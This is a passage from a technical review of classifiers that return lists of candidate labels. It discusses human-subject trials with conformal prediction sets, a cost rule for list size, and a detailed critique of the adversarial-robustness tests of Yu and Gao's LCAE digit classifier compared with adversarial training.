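Real people fall somewhere in between. Cresswell and colleagues ran a pre-registered randomised trial in which people chose one label with no help, with the model's three highest-scoring labels, or with a conformal list of varying length. The three tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in an online comment, and classify a name in a sentence, for example as a politician or a company. Each of the nine combinations of task and type of help had 50 participants.

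| Task | Average conformal list | Coverage, conformal | Coverage, three labels | Model's first label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 91.1% |

On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with three labels (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), even though the conformal lists contained the correct label slightly less often. This may be because the conformal lists were shorter or because people could tell from a list's length when to be careful, but the trial cannot separate the two. Lists did not consistently make people faster.

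High coverage does not by itself lead to good decisions. On the emotion task, people's accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three labels. About 92% of the conformal lists contained the correct label, so in roughly a third of trials people chose wrongly even though the correct label was on the list. They also did worse than the model's first label, which was right 67.2% of the time. People did worse than the model on the name task too, and beat it only on the object task.

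Cresswell and colleagues then lengthened the emotion lists from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77 while keeping the same coverage guarantee. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. The drop could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of more than a percentage point, and they did not claim it was significant. They plausibly explain it by the smaller number of single-label lists in the longer version, since people are most accurate on those and did about equally well on lists of a given length in both versions. If they are right, adding a second label may matter more than the average length, and the LCAE adds one for 43% of clean digits.

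*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) confirms in a larger experiment that long lists make the choice harder. In the experiment, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers, sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. When a list contained the correct label, people chose it more often if the list was shorter, unless the image was easy.

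Participants in one version had to choose from the list, while those in the other could answer "Other" and pick a label outside it. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, at every coverage setting that gave competitive results. Those who could answer "Other" found the correct label when the list omitted it less often than they answered wrongly when the list included it. On clean digits, the LCAE could impose the same restriction at almost no risk. The restriction would be more dangerous under attack, because an attacker who removes the correct label from the list also prevents the user from choosing it.

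The restriction can also harm people who would have been right on their own. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) find a trade-off between average accuracy and how often the lists cause this harm. Their method lets a designer limit how often the harm occurs, and that limit then determines the list size.

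Lists help less when the task is easy. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists with displays of the top label or the top k labels in a large online experiment. For easy images, people were no more accurate with conformal lists than with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. Conformal lists helped somewhat for images unlike the training data, especially when the lists were short.

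Average results can also hide harm to particular groups. In the experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), lists usually improved accuracy, but they helped less for some groups of people shown in the images, and for some groups accuracy fell. Giving every group the same coverage made the inequality worse. Similarly, lowering the LCAE's threshold only for the label 5, to raise its coverage to that of the other digits, might give users longer lists for the digits they already find hardest.

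Wrong labels in a list can be implausible as well as numerous. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal lists for medical images with the labels that several experts gave each image. Three conformal methods, tested on three networks, reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely. A doctor might waste time ruling these out or lose trust in the list.

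Adversarial digits are unusual because, by definition, a person can still read them. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a human in the loop may be the most robust defence against such attacks, although they tested no attacked images. But a person who can read the digit doesn't need a list to do so, so the list mainly helps by showing which digits need checking, and a false inclusion on an easy digit wastes a check. The list matters more when a second program makes the final choice, for example by testing whether each candidate digit makes an account number valid.

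### Weighing misses, extra labels and rejection

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a conformal list is not well defined, since the list comes with a coverage rate but no probability for each label. If probabilities are available, a designer can choose the list directly, based on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Let M be the cost of a list that omits the correct label, w the cost of each wrong label on the list, and r the cost of returning no list and asking for help. Suppose label l is correct with probability p_l. Listing it avoids an expected cost of p_l·M and adds an expected cost of (1 − p_l)·w, so the label belongs on the list if

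p_l > w / (M + w).

The expected loss of the resulting list is M times the total probability of the labels left out, plus w times the expected number of wrong labels on it. If this is more than r, the classifier should reject the image.

Suppose the loss is M = 20 for omitting the correct label, w = 1 for each wrong label listed, and r = 3 for rejecting the image. The classifier then lists every label with a probability above 4.8%. If a digit is a 7 with probability 60%, a 9 with 35%, and each of the others with about 0.6%, the list is "7, 9". Its expected loss is 20 × 0.05 = 1 for a possible miss plus 1.05 for wrong labels. The total of 2.05 is less than the loss for rejection, so the classifier should return the list. If all ten digits have a probability of 10%, the rule would list them all, with a loss of 9, so the classifier should reject the image instead.

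By this rule, a 10% threshold is right when missing the correct label is nine times as bad as listing a wrong one. This holds only if the LCAE's shares are true probabilities, and they do not appear to be. In Yu and Gao's main example, the nine unlisted labels have a combined share of 11%. If such shares were accurate, the LCAE would miss the correct label in about one such case in nine, yet it missed only three in 10,000 overall. The shares of wrong labels are probably much too high, which explains why so many wrong labels pass the threshold.

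The clean test results give a more direct answer because we can use them to add up each method's costs. The table uses w = 1 and r = 5, and includes the program that returns all ten labels whenever the CAE rejects an image.

| Cost of a miss (M) | CAE with rejection | CAE, all ten labels on rejection | LCAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 938 | 1,310 | 7,261 |
| 100 | 4,808 | 5,180 | 7,531 |
| 1,000 | 43,508 | 43,880 | 10,231 |

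With these penalties, the LCAE becomes the best option once a miss is about 170 times as bad as a wrong label. If a rejection is as bad as a miss, the LCAE overtakes the ordinary CAE at a ratio of 54, the number of extra wrong labels it returns for each image gained. A bank reading the amount on a cheque might accept such a ratio, but someone sorting old photographs by date probably would not. An attack changes the calculation because a single-label classifier then makes many more mistakes that a list can correct.

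A fixed penalty per wrong label is also a simplification. If the first extra label does the most harm, because the user then has to choose between labels, the designer should penalise it more than later ones. This would favour a rule that returns one label for most images and a fairly long list for the few whose label is in doubt.

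## Testing the list under attack

The results on clean digits show the downside of returning extra labels, but not whether those labels help against an attacker. Yu and Gao attacked their network with three methods, each at three strengths, and reported that the list still contained the right label in nearly every case.

### The nine tests

All three methods started by attacking the encoder, whose block sums determine the CAE's single label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changed each pixel by 0.01 per step, for at most 10, 20 or 30 steps. JSMA, which targets the pixels that most influence the label, changed 40, 60 or 80 pixels by any amount between black and white. The third method, which Yu and Gao call "strong", took an image already altered by 20 steps of PGD and changed each pixel again by up to 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

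The table gives the attack success rates. An attack on the single-label CAE succeeds if the network returns a wrong label, but not if it rejects the image. An attack on the LCAE succeeds if the right label is missing from the list.

| Attack | Largest total change | CAE | LCAE | Average list size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.1 per pixel | 3% | under 1% | 3.04 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2 per pixel | 15% | under 1% | 3.10 |
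| PGD, 30 steps | 0.3 per pixel | 22% | 1% | 3.13 |
| JSMA | 40 pixels | 19% | under 1% | 3.58 |
| JSMA | 60 pixels | 23% | 1% | 3.64 |
| JSMA | 80 pixels | 30% | 2% | 3.70 |
| Two-stage, 0 | 0.2 per pixel | 1% | under 1% | 2.87 |
| Two-stage, 0.1 | 0.3 per pixel | 11% | 1% | 3.22 |
| Two-stage, 0.2 | 0.4 per pixel | 34% | 4% | 3.94 |

Under attack, the lists were about twice as long as on clean digits, where they averaged 1.72 labels, although none of the attacks was meant to lengthen them.

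### What the percentages mean

It would be natural to read the 4% in the last row as the share of altered images whose lists lose the right label. Yu and Gao calculated something else. They first measured how often an attack makes the encoder choose a wrong label, then took only those images and measured how often the rest of the system failed on them. The reported rate is the product of the two:

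reported rate = (encoder's failure rate) × (failure rate of the later stage on those images).

Under ten steps of PGD, the encoder failed on about 35% of images. Of 1,000 such images, the CAE rejected 733 and gave a wrong label for 267. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 35% × 26.7% = 9.35%. Yu and Gao state this figure in their text, but their table gives 3% for the same attack, and they do not explain the difference.

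If the 35% figure is right, the LCAE's rate of under 1% means that the list omitted the right label for fewer than about 3% of the images that fooled the encoder. The encoder's failure rate under the other attacks is unpublished, but it must be at least as high as the CAE's, because the CAE can return a wrong label only when the encoder does. Under the strongest attack, the encoder therefore failed on at least 34% of images, and the list omitted the right label for between 4% and 12% of those. A list of 3.94 random digits would omit it 61% of the time, so the LCAE's lists are still far better than chance.

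The list has a clearer advantage over the CAE than the table suggests. When an attack fools the encoder, the CAE cannot return the right label and at best rejects the image. So under the weakest attack, it failed to return the right label for about 35% of images, while the LCAE returned a list of about three labels that nearly always included the right one.

The calculation also leaves out images that the encoder still labels correctly, including any where the attack has spoiled the reconstruction under the right label and so removed that label from the list. Robust list coverage counts every image, so it could be lower than the table implies.

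Yu and Gao also do not make clear which images they attacked. They write in one sentence that they made the altered images from the training set, and in another that the table's rates come from the test set. Networks often resist attacks better on images they were trained on, so a test on training images could overstate how well the defence works.

### Two attacked digits

Yu and Gao reported the ten shares for a few attacked digits. The table shows a 7 altered by ten steps of PGD and a 5 altered by JSMA in up to 80 pixels.

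| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked 7 | 6.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 27.2% | 10.6% | 20.9% |
| Attacked 5 | 6.9% | 3.3% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 18.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 21.8% | 13.1% |

With a threshold of 10%, the list for the 7 is "4, 7, 8, 9". It includes the right label, which has the largest share, so the attack fooled the encoder but left the ranking by reconstruction intact. The list for the 5 is "4, 6, 8, 9", which omits the right label, so a person choosing from it could not answer correctly.

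The reconstruction under 5 was fairly good, with an error only three times the smallest. Against a single rival, the 5 would have stayed on the list unless its error reached about nine times the smallest. But four other digits also had good reconstructions, and together they left too small a share for the 5. Lowering the threshold to 7% would have restored it, but the list would then have had six labels.

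The attacked 7 was closer to dropping off the list than its 27% share suggests. If an attacker multiplied the 7's error by 3.4 and left the other errors alone, its share would fall to 10%. The LCAE computes each error by multiplying two distances, so raising both by 84% would be enough. None of the nine tests used an attack designed to do this.

### What an attacker might want from a list

An attacker may want to remove the right label, fill the list with wrong ones, or make the classifier treat a good image as an outlier. Each goal needs its own attack.

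To remove the right label y, an attacker should look for the allowed change that maximises

Q = Σ_{j≠y} E_y / E_j,

where E_l is the combined reconstruction error under label l. Apart from a small correction for the outlier probability, the right label leaves the list when Q reaches 9. The attacked 7 has a Q of 2.6 and the attacked 5 has 12.5. Maximising Q makes the reconstruction under the right label worse and the competing reconstructions better at the same time, whichever combination is easiest.

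If the list always contains the k highest-scoring labels, the attacker needs a different score. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, a survey from 2022, gives a general form for it. With one right label, it amounts to minimising

‖δ‖² + max(0, f_y(x + δ) − f_[k+1](x + δ)),

where f_y is the score of the right label and f_[k+1] is the score in place k + 1. The second term reaches zero when the right label falls out of the top k, and the first keeps the change small.

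To fill the list with wrong labels, the attacker would like to maximise their number. But that number only changes in whole steps, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. A smooth count solves the problem:

N = Σ_{l≠y} σ((P_l − D) / T).

P_l is the share of label l, D is the inclusion threshold, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 around zero. A small value of T makes N close to the true number of wrong labels on the list. The attacker can also pursue this goal while trying to remove the right label. If each of the nine wrong digits has a share of 10.5% and the right one has 5.5%, the LCAE lists only the wrong digits.

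The attacker must raise the smallest of the ten errors to trigger the outlier answer, since the outlier probability depends only on that error. With the LCAE's settings, the list is empty once the smallest error reaches about 0.12. For the attacked 7, it was about 0.009, so the attacker would have to raise even the best reconstruction's error fourteenfold. That may be difficult, although a single change to the image can disturb all ten blocks of the code. The CAE is much easier to disable, since it rejected 733 of 1,000 inputs.

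Yu and Gao used none of these scores. They aimed PGD and JSMA at the encoder's label. The second stage of the "strong" attack may have involved the decoder, but the printed formula takes a cross-entropy between the decoder's output and a label. The decoder outputs an image, not class scores, so it is unclear what the attack optimised.

### The missing gradient

An attack on Q needs the gradient of each error E_l, which is the product of a pixel distance and a binarised distance. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its binarised value the same, so the gradient of the binarised distance is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient attack would therefore account only for the effect on the pixel distance. If a reconstruction matched the input in every binarised pixel, the gradient for that label would be zero.

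This problem, called gradient masking, makes a defence look robust because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that do exist. Schott and colleagues, citing work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner among others, described it as the most common reason earlier defences had seemed to work.

In their own tests, gradient attacks made an adversarially trained MNIST network look much more robust than it was. Under L2 attacks at a radius of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy against a standard iterative gradient attack and 91% against DeepFool. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, cut its accuracy to 37%. That attack starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

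The Boundary Attack would be easy to adapt to the LCAE. The attacker could start from an image of a different digit, whose list omits the original image's correct label, and move it towards the original while that label stays off the list. The attack needs only a yes-or-no answer at each step, so binarising does not hinder it.

A gradient attack can also work if the attacker replaces the step from black to white with a steep but smooth curve. The gradient vanishes again if the curve is very steep, and the smoothed classifier no longer matches the original if it is very shallow, so several slopes are worth trying. Schott and colleagues used a related method, the straight-through estimator, on their binarised networks. It keeps the real step when computing the output but treats it as a straight line when computing the gradient. With either method, the attack must still succeed against the unmodified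 classifier.

An attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring the effect on the score. This works for any classifier but can be weaker than using exact gradients. On an ordinary network, an iterative attack with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 0% at an L∞ radius of 0.3, while Schott and colleagues found that the same attack with estimated gradients left accuracy at 37%. A fair test would also repeat each attack from many random starting points and keep the worst result for the classifier, because a single run may get stuck.

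### A faint stroke that counts as ink

An attacker could also directly exploit the way the LCAE binarises images. Yu and Gao count a pixel as white if it is brighter than the image's average, which is low because most of a digit's image is black. A small change to a black pixel could therefore turn it white, whereas a cut at the midpoint of the brightness scale would ignore such a change.

Suppose 102 of an image's 784 pixels are fully white and the rest are black, so the average brightness is 0.13. An attacker who raises 270 black pixels to 0.2 raises the average to only 0.199. All 270 pixels are now brighter than the average, so the LCAE treats them as white. If the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.1, this attack would fail, because every black pixel would stay below the average.

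An attacker could close the top of a 7 with a faint grey stroke, changing far fewer than 270 pixels. Binarising the image would make that stroke as solid as real ink, and the image would then match a reconstructed 9 better than a reconstructed 7. This example shows how an attack might work, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed, because the stroke would also change the encoder's codes.

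### What binarising achieves without a list

Binarising the input can also make an ordinary classifier look robust. Schott and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary network on digits whose pixels they had thresholded at the midpoint, without adversarial training, reconstruction or a list. At an L∞ radius of 0.3, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 0% for the same kind of network without binarising and 88% for the adversarially trained network. The median size of the smallest successful change was 0.34 for both the network with binarised inputs and the adversarially trained one.

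The effect of binarisation depends on the norm. At an L2 radius of 1.5, the binarised network had 3% accuracy, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and push them past the midpoint, which an L∞ limit of 0.3 prevents.

Yu and Gao tested L∞ and L0 attacks but no L2 attacks. L2 is the norm in which binarising helped least and in which geometry gives longer lists an advantage. To find out what reconstruction contributes, they would need to compare the LCAE with a binarised ordinary network that returns its three or four highest-scoring labels. Running the LCAE without the binarised distance would show how much of its coverage depends on that distance.

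### Attacks on the top few labels

Researchers have tested fixed-length lists from ordinary networks with attacks designed to beat them. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) extends the DeepFool attack to lists. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest class boundary, which can take it further from the next one, so the new attack, kFool, moves it towards k boundaries at once. kFool finds the direction to each boundary, scales these directions to equal length and moves the image along their sum. It repeats this until the right label is no longer in the top k.

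The table shows how often each attack removed the network's original label from the top places on MNIST. The network, LeNet, had no defence.

| Attack | Out of first place | Out of top 2 | Out of top 3 | Out of top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient sign | 90% | 43% | 22% | 6% |
| kFool, k = 3 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 9% |
| kFool, k = 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

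Someone who tested this undefended network only with DeepFool would conclude that a two-label list always keeps the original label. With the gradient-sign attack, a five-label list would appear to keep it 94% of the time. Neither result holds when the attacker targets the list. The LCAE's coverage was measured mainly with attacks aimed at a single label, so it could be overstated for the same reason.

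Even kFool, when set to remove the label from the top three, usually moved it only to fourth or fifth place. A test should therefore use the list length that the classifier actually returns, or its real threshold if the length varies.

Attacking the longer list required larger changes to the image. On MNIST, kFool needed an average L∞ change of about 25% of the brightest pixel's value to push the original label out of the top three, compared with 11% for DeepFool to change the first label. On CIFAR-10, kFool's average change was 2.7 times DeepFool's. These gains are much larger than geometry alone can guarantee, probably because the single-label networks were far from ideal.

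These figures may also be overestimates, because kFool does not find the smallest possible change. Tursynbek and colleagues compared it with a top-k version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needed only about half the L2 change but took about 30 seconds per image, compared with half a second for kFool.

An attacker can sometimes add the same pattern to every image instead of calculating a new one each time. Tursynbek and colleagues also searched for such patterns. With an L∞ limit of 10/255, their patterns removed the original label from the top three labels for 67% to 86% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. When they used a pattern made for one network against another, the rate was between 15% and 42%.

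Other attacks also control which wrong labels appear. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) forces k chosen wrong labels into the top places in a chosen order. *TkML-AP* (2021) deals with photographs that have several correct labels. One of its attacks pushes all the correct labels out of the top k, and another brings chosen labels in. An attacker with this much control could make a false list more convincing, for example by filling it with digits that look alike.

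### Attacks that lengthen the list

The best measurements of how much an attacker can lengthen a list come from work on conformal prediction sets. The list-lengthening attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, called OPSA, maximises a smooth count of labels like the one above. It tries to raise the scores of as many other labels as possible above the right label's score. OPSA uses that score in place of the classifier's threshold, which it does not need to know.

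The experiments below used CIFAR-10, an L∞ radius of 8/255 and a coverage target of 90%. TRADES and MART are forms of adversarial training, and the last row gives results for a network trained against OPSA itself.

| Training | Clean list | PGD, 40 steps | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 2.00 | 7.07 | 7.29 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

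The lists grew to two to four times their original length. OPSA did only slightly better than PGD, which was designed to cause wrong labels, and did slightly worse against the network trained to resist it. An attack designed to lengthen the LCAE's lists might likewise add little to the 3.94 labels it already returned, but nobody appears to have tried one.

Coverage stayed near 90% in these experiments because the held-out images used to set the threshold were attacked in the same way as the test images. The attack lowered the right labels' scores, so the threshold had to be lower to keep them on the list, and this let in more wrong labels. With a fixed threshold like the LCAE's, the same attack could reduce coverage instead.

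A strong enough attack can leave a conformal set almost useless. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports tests of three conformal methods on two data sets, with 100 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255. All three methods kept good coverage, but their sets contained nearly every class.

Calibration gives the attacker another target. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers attackers who alter the held-out images instead of the new ones, which makes the threshold wrong and lowers coverage for everyone. The LCAE avoids this attack because its designers chose the 10% threshold by hand. A version calibrated on held-out digits would have to protect those digits from tampering.

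### Checking the LCAE's tests

A test should include more than a few standard attacks. Qin and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 detector whose designers reported that it caught 99% of attacks, but a later attack cut its detection rate to under 2%. The following checks draw on the methods of Qin and colleagues and Schott and colleagues, and on the conditions any valid attack must meet.

1. Attack the whole defence. Qin and colleagues did this with their reconstructive attack, following earlier advice from Carlini and Wagner. The LCAE needs an equivalent test aimed at its list.

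2. Give the attack enough steps. In the LCAE tests, ten steps of 0.01 could change a pixel by the full 0.1 only if every step went in the same direction. If the attack reversed direction once, that pixel could not reach the limit. A stronger test would allow many more steps within the same limit, so that the attack could correct its mistakes.

3. Compare attacks with the same limit. The two-stage attack with a second change of 0.1 allows the same total change as 30 steps of PGD, but its success rate against the CAE was 11% instead of 22%. With a second change of 0, it should give exactly the same images as 20 steps of PGD, yet the rates are 1% and 15%. Either the attack worked badly or Yu and Gao calculated the rows differently.

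4. Increase the limit until the defence fails. If an attacker can change every MNIST pixel by 0.5, any digit can become the same uniform grey image. The LCAE would return the same list for all of them, and that list cannot contain all ten digits, so at least one digit would always lose its label. An attack that still appeared to fail at this limit would itself be faulty. Yu and Gao stopped at 0.4, where they reported a 4% success rate.

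5. Use attacks that work in different ways. Schott and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with an attack that adds black and white noise until the label is wrong, then restores as many pixels as possible. With at most 12 changed pixels, it fooled the network on every digit. JSMA changed 40 pixels but fooled Yu and Gao's own adversarially trained network only 55% of the time. The two networks differ, but the gap suggests that JSMA was a weak test of L0 robustness.

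6. Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds. Different attacks work on different images, so the best single attack can understate the damage. In the tests by Schott and colleagues, the most effective L∞ attack reduced the accuracy of analysis by synthesis to 13%, but all the attacks together reduced it to 8%. Yu and Gao report each attack separately, and the combined failure rate of the list could be higher than any figure in their table.

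Yu and Gao published their code for the LCAE, so a researcher could attack Q directly on the 10,000 test digits and report coverage and list size over all of them. The attack would take little computation on a network of this size.

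## Comparison with adversarial training

Yu and Gao compared their list classifier with a baseline that used adversarial training, the most widely studied way to make a network's single answer more robust. In their tests, an adversarially trained network failed on up to 85% of attacked digits, while the LCAE's reported failure rate never exceeded 4%. However, the baseline was surprisingly weak and could give only one label per image.

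### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, like the adversarial form of the CAE's loss. An inner attack raises the loss, usually cross-entropy, as far as the radius allows, and an outer update lowers it. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between a short attack and a small update. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used the following procedure on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255.

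1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within ε to each.
2. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD, each of which moves every pixel by 2/255.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

The attack has to be rerun for every batch, because each update changes the network and the old perturbations soon stop working. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a loss called TRADES, which counts errors on both unaltered and perturbed images and lets the designer choose the balance between them.

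### What the training costs

With a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Training their best network also took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb they use for language models, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama took about 4 × 10²² operations. Their network, which sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, therefore took at least a fortieth as much computation to train as Llama. Once trained, though, it needs only one pass per image.

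Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The last column below covers only the 90 for which an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture had a published accuracy.

| Data set and attack | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
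| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published work instead of retraining the networks. Differences in data and training methods therefore account for some of the gap, but its direction is still clear.

On MNIST, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Schott and colleagues measured 98.8% for the standard adversarially trained network, released by Aleksander Madry and colleagues with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and 99.1% for an ordinary network. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor reason to prefer a classifier that returns a list on handwritten digits. It could be a better reason on CIFAR-100, if the right label often ranks second or third when an adversarially trained network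 gets a clean image wrong.

### The baseline in the LCAE tests

Yu and Gao ran their nine attacks on a small adversarially trained network, and the second column below gives its failure rates. The third column gives the failure rates calculated for the same network if random labels were added to its answers until its lists were as long, on average, as the LCAE's. If the network fails on a share F of images and the LCAE's lists average N labels, the calculated rate is F × (1 − (N − 1)/9), because each of the nine remaining digits is equally likely to be added.

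| Attack | Adversarially trained network | With random extra labels | LCAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 6% | 5% | under 1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 15% | 12% | under 1% |
| PGD, 30 steps | 55% | 42% | 1% |
| JSMA, 40 pixels | 55% | 39% | under 1% |
| JSMA, 60 pixels | 76% | 54% | 1% |
| JSMA, 80 pixels | 85% | 60% | 2% |
| Two-stage, 0 | 2% | 2% | under 1% |
| Two-stage, 0.1 | 18% | 14% | 1% |
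| Two-stage, 0.2 | 51% | 34% | 4% |

Random labels close only a small part of the gap, so list length alone cannot explain the LCAE's lead. But a trained network's second and third choices should be much better than random ones, and Yu and Gao did not report how often those choices were right.

Yu and Gao also write that the single-label CAE is "always better" than adversarial training, but in their table both fail on 15% of images at 20 steps of PGD. The CAE's failure rate also excludes rejections. Because its encoder failed on about 35% of images under ten steps of PGD, the CAE gave the right label for at most 65%, compared with 94% for the adversarially trained network. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might still prefer the CAE.

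Yu and Gao do not say how they trained the CAE, but the 35% suggests that they used the ordinary version of their loss rather than the adversarial one. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1, so an encoder trained with the adversarial version at a radius of at least 0.1 should have done nearly as well as the baseline. Their list of settings also gives no training radius for the CAE, which fits the ordinary loss, though it omits the baseline's radius too.

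### A weak opponent

The 30-step attack was limited to an L∞ radius of 0.3. At that radius, Madry's network kept 88.79% accuracy in later tests cited by Schott and colleagues, so it failed on about 11% of digits, while Yu and Gao's baseline failed on 55%. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) includes a similar result from another group, whose larger network kept 90.03% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at the same radius.

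The most likely explanation is the training radius. The baseline's failure rate rises from 15% to 55% as the limit goes from 0.2 to 0.3, as one would expect if the network was trained for a radius of about 0.2. Madry's network, trained for 0.3, has a similar weakness just beyond its own radius. According to Schott and colleagues, Madry's network beats their binarised model at 0.3 but would clearly lose to it at 0.35. If Yu and Gao trained the baseline for a smaller change than they tested, its 55% failure rate is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

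Model size may also matter. Based on the layer sizes that Yu and Gao give, the baseline has about 131,000 parameters, while the CAE has 69,000 in its encoder and another 1.8 million in its decoder.

The JSMA results are different because L∞ training offers no protection against that attack. In tests by Schott and colleagues, Madry's network did even worse than an ordinary one when the attacker changed only a few pixels, so the high JSMA failure rates are unsurprising. They show that L∞ training is the wrong defence against an L0 attacker. A fair comparison for the LCAE in those three rows would be a network trained on L0 attacks.

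The two-stage results are as inconsistent for the baseline as for the CAE. The baseline's failure rates under the two-stage attack are 2% and 18%, far below the 15% and 55% under PGD with the same total limits. Perhaps Yu and Gao made the two-stage images by attacking the CAE and then showed them to the baseline. That would be a much weaker test, because images that fool one network often fail to fool another.

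### One label against three or four

The scoring would have put even a strong baseline at a disadvantage. The LCAE succeeded if the right digit was anywhere on its list, which averaged between 2.87 and 3.94 labels, but the baseline had to rank the right digit first. For an attacked 7, the list "4, 7, 8, 9" counted as a success for the LCAE, while ranking 9 first and 7 second counted as a failure for the baseline.

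The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the extra labels. To separate them, a researcher would have to let the adversarially trained network return lists as long as the LCAE's, then attack it to try to remove the right label from its lists.

No new training is necessary for this. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the right label y. The right label is on a list with threshold D whenever

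−log p_y < log(1/D).

With D = 10%, the right label stays on the list if the loss is below 2.3. A loss below 0.69 means that p_y exceeds 50%, which guarantees that the right label comes first. The inner attack of adversarial training is designed to raise this same loss, so it is also an attack on a threshold list, and the outer update trains the network to resist it. If the average loss under the strongest attack were 0.23, at most a tenth of the images could have a loss of 2.3 or more, so at least nine lists in ten would keep the right label.

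A fixed-length list needs a different attack, one that pushes the right label off the list, because a label can have a low probability and still be third. Tursynbek and colleagues used their top-k attack, kFool, on networks that had been through the usual adversarial training, which protects only the first label. The attack needed larger changes to the input than it did on ordinary networks, so the training also helped to keep the right label among the first few. They measured the size of these changes, but a comparison with the LCAE would need the coverage at a fixed radius, which they did not measure.

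The conformal lists for CIFAR-10, described earlier, show that an adversarially trained network can return useful lists under attack, and that training against the list-lengthening attack OPSA can shorten the lists. CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST, so these results don't show whether the LCAE's lists are better than those of an adversarially trained network.

### A fair test on digits

Madry and colleagues have released their trained MNIST network, so anyone could run the missing comparison.

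1. On held-out clean digits, choose the probability threshold at which the network's lists average 1.72 labels, the LCAE's length on clean images.
2. Keep that threshold and attack the lists, using PGD with many steps and random starting points to lower the probability of the right label.
3. Attack the LCAE within the same limit by maximising Q, the score that removes the right label when it reaches 9.
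4. Report coverage and average list size for both methods over all 10,000 test digits, including those on which an attack failed.
5. If one method's lists are longer under attack, vary the thresholds and compare the two at equal length.

If the threshold is low enough that the list always includes the first label, that label alone gives Madry's network a coverage of about 89% at an L∞ radius of 0.3. To match the LCAE's reported failure rate of 1%, the extra labels would have to include the correct one for about nine in ten of the digits that the first label gets wrong. That would be difficult, but the LCAE would probably also fail more than 1% of the time if someone attacked its list directly.

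An even simpler baseline would return the answers of two networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Their accuracies on clean digits are 99.1% and 98.8%, so they can disagree on at most 2.1% of images. Their combined list would average no more than 1.02 labels and cover at least 99.1% of images. Under attack at a radius of 0.3, it would have at most two labels and still cover at least 88%. The LCAE has higher reported coverage, 99.97% on clean digits and about 99% under attack, but its lists average 1.72 and 3.13 labels respectively. Whether the higher coverage justifies the extra labels depends on how serious a miss is.

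### Where adversarial training stands on photographs

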